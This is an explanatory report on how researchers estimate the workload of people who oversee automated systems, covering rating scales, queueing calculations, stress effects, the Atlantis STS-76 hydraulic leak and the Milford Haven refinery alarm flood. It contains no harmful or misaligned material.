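# Modelling the cognitive workload of human operators who oversee automated systems under stress and escalation

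## What operator workload is and how it is estimated

Cognitive workload is the share of a person's limited attention, memory and thinking time that a task takes up at a given moment. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, estimate it mostly for jobs in which mistakes have serious consequences, such as running nuclear control rooms, directing air traffic and piloting drones remotely. More recently, the question of workload has also come up for staff who help robotaxis when they run into problems and for programmers who check code that AI agents write. All of these jobs involve supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated system, sets its goals and steps in when needed, without operating it continuously. An operator may have little to do for hours and then face several failures within a minute. Estimates of workload help designers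 decide how many operators a system needs, how much work to pass to them, and what the system should do when they cannot keep up.

Workload is awkward to measure because it depends on both the task and the operator. Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, describe it as the mental resources a task demands relative to those the operator can supply. They distinguish it from task load, the amount of work that arrives from outside. Twelve alarms an hour are the same task load for everyone, but they may be easy for a veteran and overwhelm a tired trainee. Workload also depends on the kind of demand. Wickens (2008), drawing on studies of pilots doing several things at once, explains interference between tasks by the mental resources they share, so two listening tasks interfere with each other more than a listening task and a visual task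 do.

Workload is distinct from performance. Two operators may both answer every alarm correctly, one with capacity to spare and the other at the limit, and the difference will not be visible until the next fault. This is one reason why Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, class workload as a "precursor" to behaviour, separate from behaviour itself and from mission success. They argue that mission results alone often don't show why a team struggled or what to redesign. They also reviewed their own laboratory's experiments and found that they had measured reaction times and accuracy fairly consistently, but had neglected how operators divided their attention and had gathered many overlapping measures that added nothing.

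Situation awareness, which also belongs to that class, means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will probably happen next. Lower workload does not always improve it. A pilot in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* recalled that in older cockpits the workload was high "but you were always aware of what's going on". Automation took over much of the manual work and left pilots to oversee functions they no longer performed. Maintaining situation awareness itself takes effort, so an operator who looks idle may have lost it or may be working hard to keep it.

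### Ratings, second tasks and body signals

The most common way to measure workload is to ask operators to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance (how well people think they did), effort and frustration. After a task, the operator marks each one on a line that researchers score from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, the operator also compares all fifteen pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add the results and divide by fifteen. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average of the ratings.

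The questionnaire can detect strain that does not show in an operator's performance, but it is poorly suited to incidents. Planke and colleagues point out that operators usually fill in such forms afterwards or at long intervals, because asking more often would distract them from the work. The answers are also open to bias, partly because people tend to judge an episode by its worst moment and its ending. A questionnaire completed after a forty-minute emergency gives one score for the whole period, so it cannot show when the operator fell behind. Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest that ratings may describe how operators see themselves and be only loosely connected to brain activity or task performance.

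A second method uses a side task to measure spare capacity. The operator does the real job and also presses a button on hearing a tone. As the real job demands more, less capacity is left for the tone, and responses slow down or stop. This gives a reading every few seconds, whereas a questionnaire gives one per session. But the side task interferes with the job, and nobody would add a tone task to a real emergency. An existing duty, such as answering routine radio calls, can serve as a less obtrusive side task. Once the operator has no spare capacity and drops the side task altogether, the measure cannot distinguish slight overload from severe overload.

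Researchers can also estimate workload from physiological signals, without questioning operators or giving them an extra task. They record the electrical activity of the brain, where higher workload tends to bring more power in the theta band (4–7 Hz) at the front of the head and less in the alpha band (8–12 Hz) at the back. They also track heart rhythm, blinking, pupil size and the randomness of a person's gaze. These readings are continuous, so they can follow changes during an incident, but factors other than workload also affect them. Blinks contaminate brain recordings, room lighting changes pupil size, and fear raises an operator's heart rate whether or not the problem is mentally demanding.

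Planke and colleagues tested brain and eye recordings on five aerospace students, who searched for wildfires with several simulated drones while the task got harder over half an hour. The two signals together had an average correlation of 0.73 with a performance index from the mission data, higher than either signal alone. This is encouraging but limited evidence. A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation, and because difficulty rose through the session, fatigue or anything else that builds up over thirty minutes could have contributed. Estimating workload live from such signals is a separate problem, which arises in the control of robot swarms.

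The three kinds of measure can also disagree. An operator who tries harder may perform better while reporting a higher workload. Researchers therefore tend to collect several measures at once. In a 2026 study of adaptive automation, the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory had 24 army aviators perform simulated flight tasks and recorded ratings, performance, heart and eye measures, and scores on a situation awareness test.

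### Busy time and waiting time

Someone planning a control room that does not exist yet has nobody to give a questionnaire to. What the planner may have is a forecast of how often requests will arrive and how long each will take, and from these it is possible to calculate utilisation, the fraction of time an operator is busy with tasks:

utilisation (u) = arrival rate × handling time ÷ number of operators

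Handling time is the time an operator needs to understand and settle one request, alarm or decision. If an operator receives 42 requests an hour and each takes 60 seconds, the operator is busy for 42 minutes of the hour, so u, the fraction of time the operator is busy, is 0.70.

Seventy per cent sounds comfortable, and if requests came at even intervals it would be: each would find the operator free. Real requests bunch together. The standard model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has requests arriving at random, independently of each other, with handling times that also vary at random around their average (exponentially, in the technical sense). For a single operator the average wait before the operator starts on a request is then

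average wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

The number of requests in the system includes the one the operator is working on. Over a long steady period, this number rises from any value to the next as often as it falls back, so each value is u times as probable as the one below it. The average is therefore u/(1 − u). On average, that many requests are ahead of a new one when it arrives, and each takes one handling time.

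For 60-second tasks the formula gives these values. Backlog here means requests that have arrived and are still waiting for an operator.

| Utilisation | Requests per hour | Average wait (seconds) | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 42 | 140 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 54 | 540 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 1,140 | 18 |

Going from 54 to 57 requests an hour, a change that hardly anyone would notice on a shift log, more than doubles the wait. This steepness is a good argument for leaving operators a margin of free time. (A limit of 70% busy time turns up in air traffic control.)

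The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. For an operator who is busy 90% of the time, the wait would fall from 540 seconds to 270 if every task took exactly 60 seconds, and rise to 1,350 if the standard deviation of handling times were twice the average. If two operators, each busy 90% of the time, shared one queue and could both handle any request, the wait would be about 256 seconds. In many control rooms, however, only one person knows the system that has broken, so the other operator can't take the request.

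The formula does not work at 100%. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows for as long as the excess lasts, so there is no stable average wait. One operator with 60-second tasks can clear 60 requests an hour. If 80 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour, and after three hours 60 requests are waiting and a new one must wait an hour. If demand then drops back to the comfortable 42 an hour, the operator reduces the backlog by only 18 requests an hour and needs another three hours and twenty minutes to clear it.

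An average over a whole shift can hide short periods of overload. If three requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, a single operator who handles about one a minute will end up about 20 behind, even if no other requests arrive that day. The assumption that requests are independent is weakest in the situations that planners worry about, when one broken component or power cut produces many requests at once.

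Utilisation also leaves out time spent monitoring. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for the Australian defence department, describes simulator experiments that counted operators as busy while they replanned a vehicle's path or approved a weapon, but not while they monitored. Yet people who do long monitoring tasks in the laboratory rate them near the top of the NASA-TLX scale, above mental arithmetic and memory search, mostly because of mental demand and frustration. An operator at 30% utilisation is available for new requests 70% of the time, but may not be rested.

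### What stress changes

The queueing calculation treats handling time as a fixed property of the task, but people work differently under stress. According to the psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control, people compare how they are doing with what they are trying to achieve. When demands rise and their performance falls short, they can put in more effort, which is tiring, or accept a lower standard. Mostly they protect the main goal, but they neglect side tasks, deal with whatever comes next instead of planning ahead, and become fatigued. Peter Hancock and Joel Warm's 1989 model of stress and attention is broadly similar, but adds that the task itself can be a source of stress, just as heat or noise can.

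Some of the best evidence on side tasks comes from flight simulators. *Strategic Task Management*, a chapter of a 1993 US National Research Council volume, describes an experiment by Segal and Wickens in which licensed pilots had to fly and navigate a simulated helicopter accurately, solve spatial problems as a second priority, and make keyboard entries when time allowed. When the workload jumped, the pilots kept up their flying, but they did worse on the spatial problems and skipped most of the keyboard entries. These priorities were sensible, but the pilots did not move the minor tasks to quieter periods, although they had the chance, and some put them off early in the flight when they had time to spare. A second simulator study, by Raby and colleagues, found the same failure to reschedule, but in that study flying accuracy fell as workload rose, while the pilots gave even more time to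 the most urgent of the separate tasks. So operators strongly tend to protect the main task, though not always, at least under the mild stress of a simulator.

Overloaded operators often neglect log entries or reply late to routine messages before the overload becomes visible in their main task.

Attention narrows too. A classic hypothesis, which J. A. Easterbrook put forward in 1959, is that high arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. In Hockey's own experiments with loud noise, people looked less at the edges of a display and more at the central, high-priority part. Broadbent and Gregory found that noise also made people more confident: asked whether they had detected a signal, they chose "sure yes" or "sure no" more often and "unsure" less. The standard example from aviation is the Eastern Air Lines crash in the Everglades in 1972, when the crew were so occupied with a landing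 gear problem that they failed to monitor their altitude. (Accidents are shaky evidence for any one mechanism, as the National Research Council panel itself warned, since poor training or bad cockpit design can produce the same outcome.)

In an emergency, operators are more likely to have trouble noticing that it is time to switch tasks, and choosing what to switch to, than making the switch. Switching is not slow in itself, since people in laboratory experiments can stop an action within 200 to 400 milliseconds of a signal.

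These effects also lengthen the queue. Suppose stress or a more complicated problem raises the average handling time from 60 to 75 seconds for the operator who receives 42 requests an hour. Utilisation then rises from 70% to 87.5%, and the average wait from 140 to 525 seconds, with no increase in requests. Escalation, the process by which a spreading fault raises the thinking and coordination required of the people handling it, can therefore overload an operator even when the number of alarms stays the same.

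### The inverted U

Textbooks and engineering reports often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance poor when the operator has too little to do, best at a moderate workload, and poor again under overload. Planke and colleagues use this curve, and so do Wang and Kosowski, who say it was inspired by the Yerkes-Dodson law.

That law comes from a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to tell a white box from a black one, gave them an electric shock when they chose wrongly, and counted how many trials they needed to learn. A medium shock produced the fastest learning when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when they were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks produced faster learning across the whole range. Later writers replaced shock with arousal and learning with performance, and human factors engineers then replaced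 arousal with workload. Each substitution may be defensible, but the mouse experiment provides no evidence for any of them.

The ends of the curve have better support than its shape. Long, dull monitoring leads to missed signals, and overload leads to errors and delay. But dull monitoring is not really a state of low arousal or low workload. Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared a three-hour session of watching for faint changes in a light with a hectic session of operating buttons, levers and pedals, and stress hormones rose in both. Monitoring also gets high NASA-TLX scores, so it is hard to say whether a bored operator belongs on the left of the horizontal axis, based on the number of tasks, or on the right, based on felt effort. This freedom lets the curve fit nearly any result, because any mistake can be explained by workload that was too low or too high.

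The evidence on effort fits a performance curve with a plateau better than one with a single peak. The aviation briefing note *Workload (OGHFA BN)* describes performance as staying high over a wide range of demand because the operator works harder to maintain it, and declining only when demand begins to exceed capacity. Hancock and Warm's model has a similar shape, with a broad zone in which people adapt successfully and steep drops at both edges. On this account, no single level of workload is best. An operator near the edge of the plateau performs as well as one in the middle, so designers need to measure effort or spare capacity as well as errors.

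### From quiet to overload

A workload transition is a sudden move from a quiet period to a demanding one. The standard work on the subject is *Workload Transition* (Huey and Wickens, 1993), which grew out of a US Army request to the National Research Council. In 1988 the Army was planning smaller tank crews, who might wait near a battlefield for up to 72 hours before an order to fight, and it asked how such long periods of underload affect people. The panel decided that underload was fairly well understood and that the real problem was what came after it. The volume also covers airliners, nuclear plants, ships and emergency rooms. Its opening chapter describes the common situation, in which a team must coordinate, an event occurs at an unexpected time after a long wait, and the consequences bring danger, stress and a sudden increase in workload or a change in its kind.

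The panel found many case histories and very little research. It called the knowledge base on performance after a sudden change in workload "sparse" in its closing chapter, *Recommendations for Research*, and the experiments it did have gave conflicting results. Krulewitz and colleagues had people watch for signals in a stream of events. Those who switched abruptly from a slow stream to a fast one detected fewer signals than those who had the fast stream throughout, so the quiet period hurt their performance. Gluckman changed the number of tasks instead. People who went from one monitoring task to two did no worse than those who had two throughout, but people who went from two tasks to one did badly for a while, as if the busy period had depleted them.

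Later results have been just as mixed. *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload can Improve Multitasking* (Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 21 students ran a simulated drone mission. They watched up to 16 video feeds for targets, rerouted aircraft, fixed fuel leaks and answered messages, in 15-minute scenarios with low, high, gradually rising or suddenly rising workload. Response times and accuracy were better when the workload changed than when it stayed constant, and it made little difference whether the rise was gradual or sudden. The researchers tentatively suggest that a change prompts people to reconsider how much effort the task needs, which is close to Hockey's theory.

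This finding fits poorly with the inverted U, since the same level of demand went with different performance depending on what had come before. It offers only limited reassurance about control rooms, because the students had spent a few quiet minutes in a laboratory rather than three days in a tank or a night shift at a power plant. They were also in no danger and had not lost any sleep. A sudden rise in demand does not seem to damage performance by itself, but long waits, fatigue, fear and an unfamiliar fault may well do so, and hardly any experiment combines them.

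The evidence for advance warning is somewhat firmer. In the helicopter study, pilots who had reliable information about coming changes in workload did better on many of their tasks. Warnings can make things worse if they are unreliable or draw attention away from the current state of the system. The panel recommended that emergency procedures have as few steps as possible and state briefly what the operator should do, not just what is forbidden.

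### Are these constructs real?

Some researchers think human factors relies too heavily on workload and situation awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that the field is prone to "folk models", everyday notions presented as science. Their main example was complacency, but the criticism also applies to workload and situation awareness. They wrote that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad concept into measurable parts, are hard to falsify, and are applied to situations they were never meant for. An investigator who infers overload from a missed alarm and then explains the missed alarm by overload is reasoning in a circle. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted the field to study what people observably do and rely less on inferred mental states.

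In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that workload, situation awareness and trust in automation rest on a large body of experiments, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and that they are distinct from performance. The last point matters most because it lets researchers avoid the circular argument of inferring high workload from an error and then using it to explain that error. A workload measurement taken at 10:00 can help explain a missed alarm at 10:05 if it predicted the miss, because that prediction could have been wrong.

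Current practice may not live up to this. Babaei and Dingler count more than 19,000 citations for the NASA-TLX, and in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* they report severe problems in how studies of human-computer interaction apply it. Researchers have mostly stopped using rival questionnaires, although some performed at least as well in comparisons, and they have labelled the ends of the scales inconsistently since the 1980s. There is some risk that workload will come to mean whatever the NASA-TLX measures. One proposal accepts this, holding that a workload score, much like a score for quality of life, has no reality beyond the procedure that produces it and is justified only by predicting something people care about. This seems about right for staffing and design, but it is a demanding standard because many published scores have never been tested as predictors of anything.

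Situation awareness has been criticised more heavily, because investigators and courts have begun to accuse individual operators of having "lost" it. *Broken components versus broken systems* defends the concept by arguing that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and that the system loses it. *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) objects more broadly to treating people as components of a machine. That objection applies almost directly to the queueing model, which treats the operator as a "server" with an average handling time. Real operators improvise, ask a colleague for help, or decide that half of the requests can wait. The model is still good for finding arrangements that cannot work even on favourable assumptions, but it is much less good at predicting what a capable team will do once the plan has failed.

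Resilience is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when demands exceed what its designers planned for. Two control rooms may have identical workload estimates, both running at 70% utilisation, until the same storm overwhelms them equally. In one, requests pile up unread while each stranded machine waits for an answer. In the other, the machines can stop safely by themselves, a supervisor can call in two more people, and the software holds back routine notices until the backlog clears.

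## A hydraulic leak during a space shuttle launch: how one fault multiplies the work

The queueing model assumes that requests arrive from outside. During a serious fault, the people dealing with it also create work for each other, because each answer raises questions that someone else has to settle. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) explains this escalation using a well-documented hydraulic leak on the space shuttle Atlantis in March 1996. The leak did little harm and the mission, STS-76, ended safely, but it created work for dozens of people over nine days.

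### From two controllers to Moscow

NASA ran shuttle flights from a control centre in Houston. About sixteen controllers sat in a front room, each responsible for one group of systems, under a flight director who made the final decisions. Specialists in back rooms supported them. They all talked over voice loops, audio channels that any controller could hear but only certain people could speak on.

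A few minutes after launch, a back-room specialist saw the hydraulic fluid level falling in a system driven by one of the shuttle's three auxiliary power units, and told the mechanical systems controller in the front room. The symptoms clearly indicated a leak, and the urgent question was whether to abort the climb to orbit. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, annotates two minutes of the conversation. The two controllers estimated the leak rate separately, compared their answers and settled on 0.3% to 0.6% a minute. The cut-off for an abort was 1% a minute, so the flight could continue.

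The margin may have been smaller than they thought. Fricke (1996), in *STS-76 Space Shuttle Mission Report*, gives the leak rate as about 1% a minute, although the two figures may cover different parts of the ascent.

With an abort ruled out, the team had to plan its response before the shuttle settled into orbit. It wanted to protect the leaking system and learn more about the leak, but these aims conflicted because a system that is switched off reveals little. The controllers decided to change the order for shutting down the power units. Closing an isolation valve had not stopped the loss, and the fluid had dropped from 63% to 54% of capacity. The crew switched the leaking system to low pressure, shut down the other two units and left its unit running for four more minutes. The fluid level held roughly steady. That result was still useful nine days later, when the crew ran the suspect unit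 for less than eight minutes around landing, at low pressure throughout, while the other two ran for about 59 and 86 minutes.

Meanwhile, more people became involved. Controllers for other systems listened in on the mechanical team's voice loop. The mechanical controller had at first recommended cutting the mission to three days, so the other controllers each had to estimate how a shorter flight would affect their own system. The engineers who had designed the power units wanted more information, and a series of meetings followed about the docking with the Russian space station Mir and the return to Earth. Some issues came up again after the group had settled them. A management team reviewed the data and chose to fly the full mission.

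Russian controllers then asked Houston to close vent doors at the rear of the shuttle, in case leaked fluid caused contamination. Houston sent up new temperature limits for a hydraulic pump. Before landing, the crew used a pump of that kind to test the flight controls instead of starting a power unit. This was the first time an anomaly had forced a shuttle crew to do so. Managers also adopted stricter weather rules for landing. According to NASA's *STS-76 Mission Summary*, they called off landing attempts in Florida two days in a row because of the weather, and the shuttle landed in California.

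### The escalation principle

The escalation principle links a cascade of effects in the machine to a rise in the thinking and coordination that people need to respond. A fault disturbs the parts connected to the one that failed, those parts disturb others, and readings change all over the control room. People then have more to watch and more possible explanations to test, and they must revise plans while checking whether their last action worked. They often need knowledge that someone else has, and they must tell anyone whose work the problem may affect. Woods and Patterson argue that both the cascade and the demands on people grow as a situation moves from the textbook case to the non-routine and then to the exceptional. Each also affects the other, since acting too late or too quickly can make the fault worse.

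The leak illustrates the second process much better than the first. The fault hardly spread. One reservoir lost fluid for a while and then stopped leaking. Counting alarms is a reasonable way to follow a cascading fault in a refinery, but here it would have shown almost nothing. The work grew because the weakened hydraulic system affected the docking, the length of the mission and the landing, and different people were responsible for each.

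A fault can multiply the work without being serious, as happened on an earlier flight, STS-62. Controllers saw unexpectedly high pressure in a fuel pump and tried five interventions, with contradictory results. Over several days, they and the engineers found nineteen possible explanations, including a fuel leak that would have started a fire on re-entry. The best explanation turned out to be that water in the fuel line had frozen and thawed. This barely affected the mission, but nobody could treat the problem as minor until they knew the cause. How much thinking a fault requires seems to depend on how serious it might be and how poorly people understand it, as well as on the damage it actually does.

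### Help at the wrong time

If demand rises this steeply during faults, a designer who aims for low average workload may cut work in quiet hours but add to it in busy ones. Suppose an operator has 30 minutes of work in each of seven quiet hours and 50 minutes in one busy hour. A new tool saves six minutes in every quiet hour but adds eight minutes of set-up and checking in the busy one. Total work falls from 260 minutes to 226, but utilisation in the busy hour rises from 83% to 97%. With one-minute tasks, the queueing formula gives an increase in average wait from five minutes to 29, if the busy period lasts long enough for the queue to settle.

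Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, called this pattern "clumsy automation", in which the automation helps when people have time to spare but adds tasks when they are busiest. For example, a flight management computer handles much of the navigation during cruise, but if air traffic control changes the runway late in the descent, the pilots may have to look down and reprogram it. Woods and Patterson conclude that designers should examine how a tool changes busy periods and the transition into them, and whether people can still manage their own workload.

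Designers can easily miss the problem. Routine situations far outnumber escalating ones, so designers mostly see the tool working well. Experienced operators also make the problem harder to notice, because when events speed up they abandon awkward modes or whole systems and still get the work done.

Early AI diagnostic systems had a related flaw. These expert systems applied stored rules to work out what had gone wrong. Users would not accept a diagnosis without reasons, so developers added explanations. The program produced them only after finishing the diagnosis, which was tolerable in the static test problems that developers mostly used. In a live incident, an explanation might appear while the operator was testing another theory or watching the effect of a repair. The software took no account of how busy the operator was or how important its message was. To use the message, the operator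 had to look away from the process and reconcile the diagnosis with the other displays.

Many operators ignored these diagnostic systems. Woods and Patterson cite one case documented by Roger Remington and Michael Shafto, and a wider set of case studies by Jane Malin and colleagues at NASA. They add that the nuclear industry had already abandoned automated fault diagnosis in the early 1980s, after systems without AI made the data overload worse. Human colleagues usually explain their reasoning as they go, so a listener can object early and has less to absorb at the end. The systems' diagnoses may have been correct, but even a correct diagnosis can be useless if operators have no attention to spare for reading it.

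### How mission control coped

The voice loops let controllers follow each other's reasoning as it developed. Patterson and colleagues observed controllers for more than 130 hours, during four missions and 27 simulations. Each controller usually listened to at least four loops at once, turning the important ones up and the others down. When the mechanical controller reported the leak to the flight director, everyone else heard the same short summary, and those who wanted detail could switch to the mechanical team's own loop. This let them start preparing answers before anyone asked, without interrupting the two people diagnosing the leak.

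Before calling a colleague, a controller would also listen to that colleague's loop to judge whether they were too busy to interrupt. During the leak, the controller responsible for the booster engines waited for a pause before giving a routine report. Anyone who received a badly timed call could answer "Standby".

NASA had also set up conference loops in advance for groups likely to need to talk to each other in a predictable failure. Letting people create any channel they liked would have been more flexible, but they would have had to decide during an emergency whom to include. This is the reverse of clumsy automation, because setting up the loops took effort in quiet periods and helped in busy ones. The evidence is observational, with no comparison to a mission control that lacked the loops.

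On-call staff also prepared by learning the state of the mission before anything went wrong, so they would need less explanation if called in. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, observed sixteen shift handovers during STS-76 and found that updates relied heavily on what the incoming controller already knew. Controllers who had missed an update could be unprepared for what came next. An organisation that cuts its regular staff and relies on calling in experts therefore has to pay those experts for some time spent following operations during quiet periods.

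The coordination added work, but it also produced better decisions. Watts-Perotti and Woods (2009), in *Cooperative Advocacy*, compare STS-76 with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, when managers treated a debris strike at launch as a side issue. During the leak, people with different responsibilities checked each other's assessments and kept the team from settling on one view too early. In the Columbia case, the groups were fragmented and those checks were missing. Two cases with known endings can't prove that this difference caused the outcomes, and a leak with a numerical abort limit is easier to take seriously than unmeasured damage. But the comparison is a reason not to reduce workload by leaving people out.

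### What an extra responder costs

Software companies face similar incidents when an online service fails, usually with staff in several places. *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (Maguire, 2019) describes an outage that began with a user asking about error messages at 9:22 a.m. Within a minute, five engineers were checking logs and dashboards. In under seven minutes, the responders had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes, ten people were working on the outage and had contacted the support teams of three other services and a community channel of 4,700 users.

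In an outage, a second operator can help only after somebody has noticed that the team needs help, worked out who has the right skills, reached that person, waited for a reply, arranged access to the tools and explained what has happened so far. The queueing formula leaves out these steps, so in it a second operator reduces the load on the first immediately. If the briefing takes ten minutes of a busy engineer's time, the newcomer has to save that engineer more than ten minutes before the team gains anything. The number of possible conversations also rises quickly with team size, from 10 pairs among five people to 45 among ten.

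Chat channels keep a record of the discussion, but Maguire found that newcomers trying to catch up had to scroll through a dense list of messages to find which theories were still being considered. When they asked for a briefing, they interrupted the diagnosis. Some responders therefore moved to private channels to think without interruption, but nobody else could follow their progress there. Companies often treat this as a breach of procedure, but Maguire recommends supporting such subgroups and linking their findings to the main response.

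She is also sceptical of putting one incident commander in charge of the response, a practice that software companies borrowed from the emergency services. Commanders must understand the fault well enough to make decisions while keeping track of who is doing what, and in a fast incident they tend to fall behind on one or the other. Maguire (2020), in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, draws on 62 incidents at four organisations and reports that incident command can slow the fix. Mission control also had one person in charge, but controllers could get information from the loops without going through the flight director, so the bottleneck may come more from routing every update through the commander than from having one.

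### How fast does demand rise?

The escalation principle is limited because it comes from observed incidents and gives no rate at which work increases with trouble. Woods and Patterson expect "escalation gradients" to differ between industries, but they do not define a unit for these gradients or estimate their size. Without a number, the claim that more trouble brings more work is hard to disprove, and a staffing planner cannot use it to choose between three operators and four.

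A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why it matters how many new tasks each finished task creates. If that number averages k, and k is below 1, one initial task leads to 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), tasks in total. That is two tasks at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9. At k = 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, so the work keeps growing until something lowers k, such as a firm diagnosis or a decision that some questions can wait. Real tasks differ in size and k would change during an incident, but even a rough estimate of k would be more useful to a planner than average workload.

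Alarm counts at a refinery and the backlog of calls from stranded robotaxis measure the work a fault sends to people, but leave out most of the work those people then create for each other. Maguire's timeline comes closer to measuring that added work, with five responders after one minute and ten within ten minutes, but it covers only one outage. As a looser parallel from ordinary software projects, *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* (Herbsleb, 2017) reports that the number of people working on an item at Lucent Technologies was a powerful predictor of delay. Harder items may need more people and more time, so the finding does not establish how much of the delay came from coordination.

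Traffic on mission control's voice loops could also serve as a measure of workload. Patterson and colleagues noted that a complex fault produced more talk between teams, and that controllers could judge the pace of events by listening to it. Researchers could plot the number of active loops or messages per minute and compare the curves across incidents, but these counts would miss the mental effort of controllers who are not speaking.

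## A refinery alarm flood: counting alarms as a measure of workload

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, alarms became a large part of the operators' work, whereas most of the work during the shuttle leak came from people's questions to each other. On 24 July 1994, a cloud of hydrocarbons exploded at the refinery, five hours after a lightning storm disrupted the plant. The minutes before the explosion are a standard example of an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, investigated the accident, and the process industries later adopted alarm rates as a measure of how much an operator can handle.

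### Five hours at Milford Haven

The storm struck shortly before eight in the morning. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, and staff shut the unit down. The lightning also disturbed several other units, including the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Staff kept the cracker running.

The upset interrupted the flow of liquid through a series of columns that separate the cracker's products. A valve at the outlet of one column, the debutaniser, closed and stayed closed when the flow returned, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering until the column was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas.

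For hours, the operators tried to bring down the pressure and restart a gas compressor that had tripped because liquid had got into it, while the column went on filling. No screen compared the flow into the column with the flow out. Liquid then filled the drum meant to catch it before it reached the flare. The refinery had earlier modified the drum's pumping system without assessing the consequences, so the drum could no longer empty quickly. A corroded outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited some 110 metres away at 1:23 p.m. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

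According to HSE, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and done nothing else, each operator would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm. They could get little help from the alarm priorities, because the plant had classed 87% of its roughly 2,000 configured alarms as high priority.

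HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the alarm flood as one of several causes, along with the faulty valve, poor maintenance, the unassessed modification, the lack of an overview and the attempts to keep the unit running. Even with few alarms, the operators would still have had a false valve reading. But by the end, they had to find any alarm that pointed to the full column or the full drum among hundreds of others.

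HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor effectively, making safety-critical ones easy to distinguish, and not letting the ultimate safety of a plant depend on an operator's response to an alarm. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a review commissioned by HSE and published in 1998 concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry and preventable. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems with numerical limits.

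### From a count to a model

An alarm rate measures task load. Estimating workload from it also requires the time an operator takes to handle each alarm. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes how researchers estimated this time from video recordings of operators in simulator training for plant upsets. They coded what the operators did in response to alarms, measured how often each kind of behaviour occurred and how long it took, and estimated an average of about 49 seconds per alarm. Earlier research on workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives a limit of one alarm every 61 seconds, or about one a minute.

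This matches the limit in EEMUA 191 of ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset. The calculation supports that limit but was not its basis, because the handling-time study appeared in 2004, five years after the guide. According to an article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the targets in EEMUA 191 and the two later standards, ISA-18.2 from the United States and the international IEC 62682, rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees.

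The table below gives the categories in the 1999 guide. The guide left two ranges unlabelled, 2–5 alarms in normal running and 10–20 after an upset, so Reising and Montgomery supplied those labels. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how busy one operator would be if each alarm took 49 seconds.

| Alarms in ten minutes | Normal running | After a major upset | Time busy with alarms |
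|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable | Under 8% |
| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable | 8–16% |
| 2–5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable | 16–41% |
| 5–10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable | 41–82% |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with | 82–163% |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with | 163–817% |
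| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive | Over 817% |

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 use similar values, with 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 was published in November 2024. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on these documents for its working definition of an alarm flood, which begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five in ten minutes.

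The limits for normal running cannot come from the same calculation, because one alarm every ten minutes would occupy an operator for only 8% of the time. They make more sense as a way to leave time for the operator's other work, such as adjusting the process, talking to field staff and filling in records. The limit for upsets is workable only if the operator drops nearly all of that other work, and even then it leaves little margin. If ten alarms arrive every ten minutes and each takes 49 seconds to handle, the queueing formula gives an average wait of more than three and a half minutes, provided the rate lasts long enough for the queue to settle. The guide warns that even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult if several need a complex response.

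For Milford Haven, the model gives 275 × 49 seconds, or about 225 minutes of work, for two operators who had 22 minutes between them. This was roughly ten times their capacity. A crude measure is adequate here because the overload is clear even without an exact handling time. Its weaknesses matter more near the limit of operators' capacity, where plant managers have to decide whether 15 alarms in ten minutes is safe.

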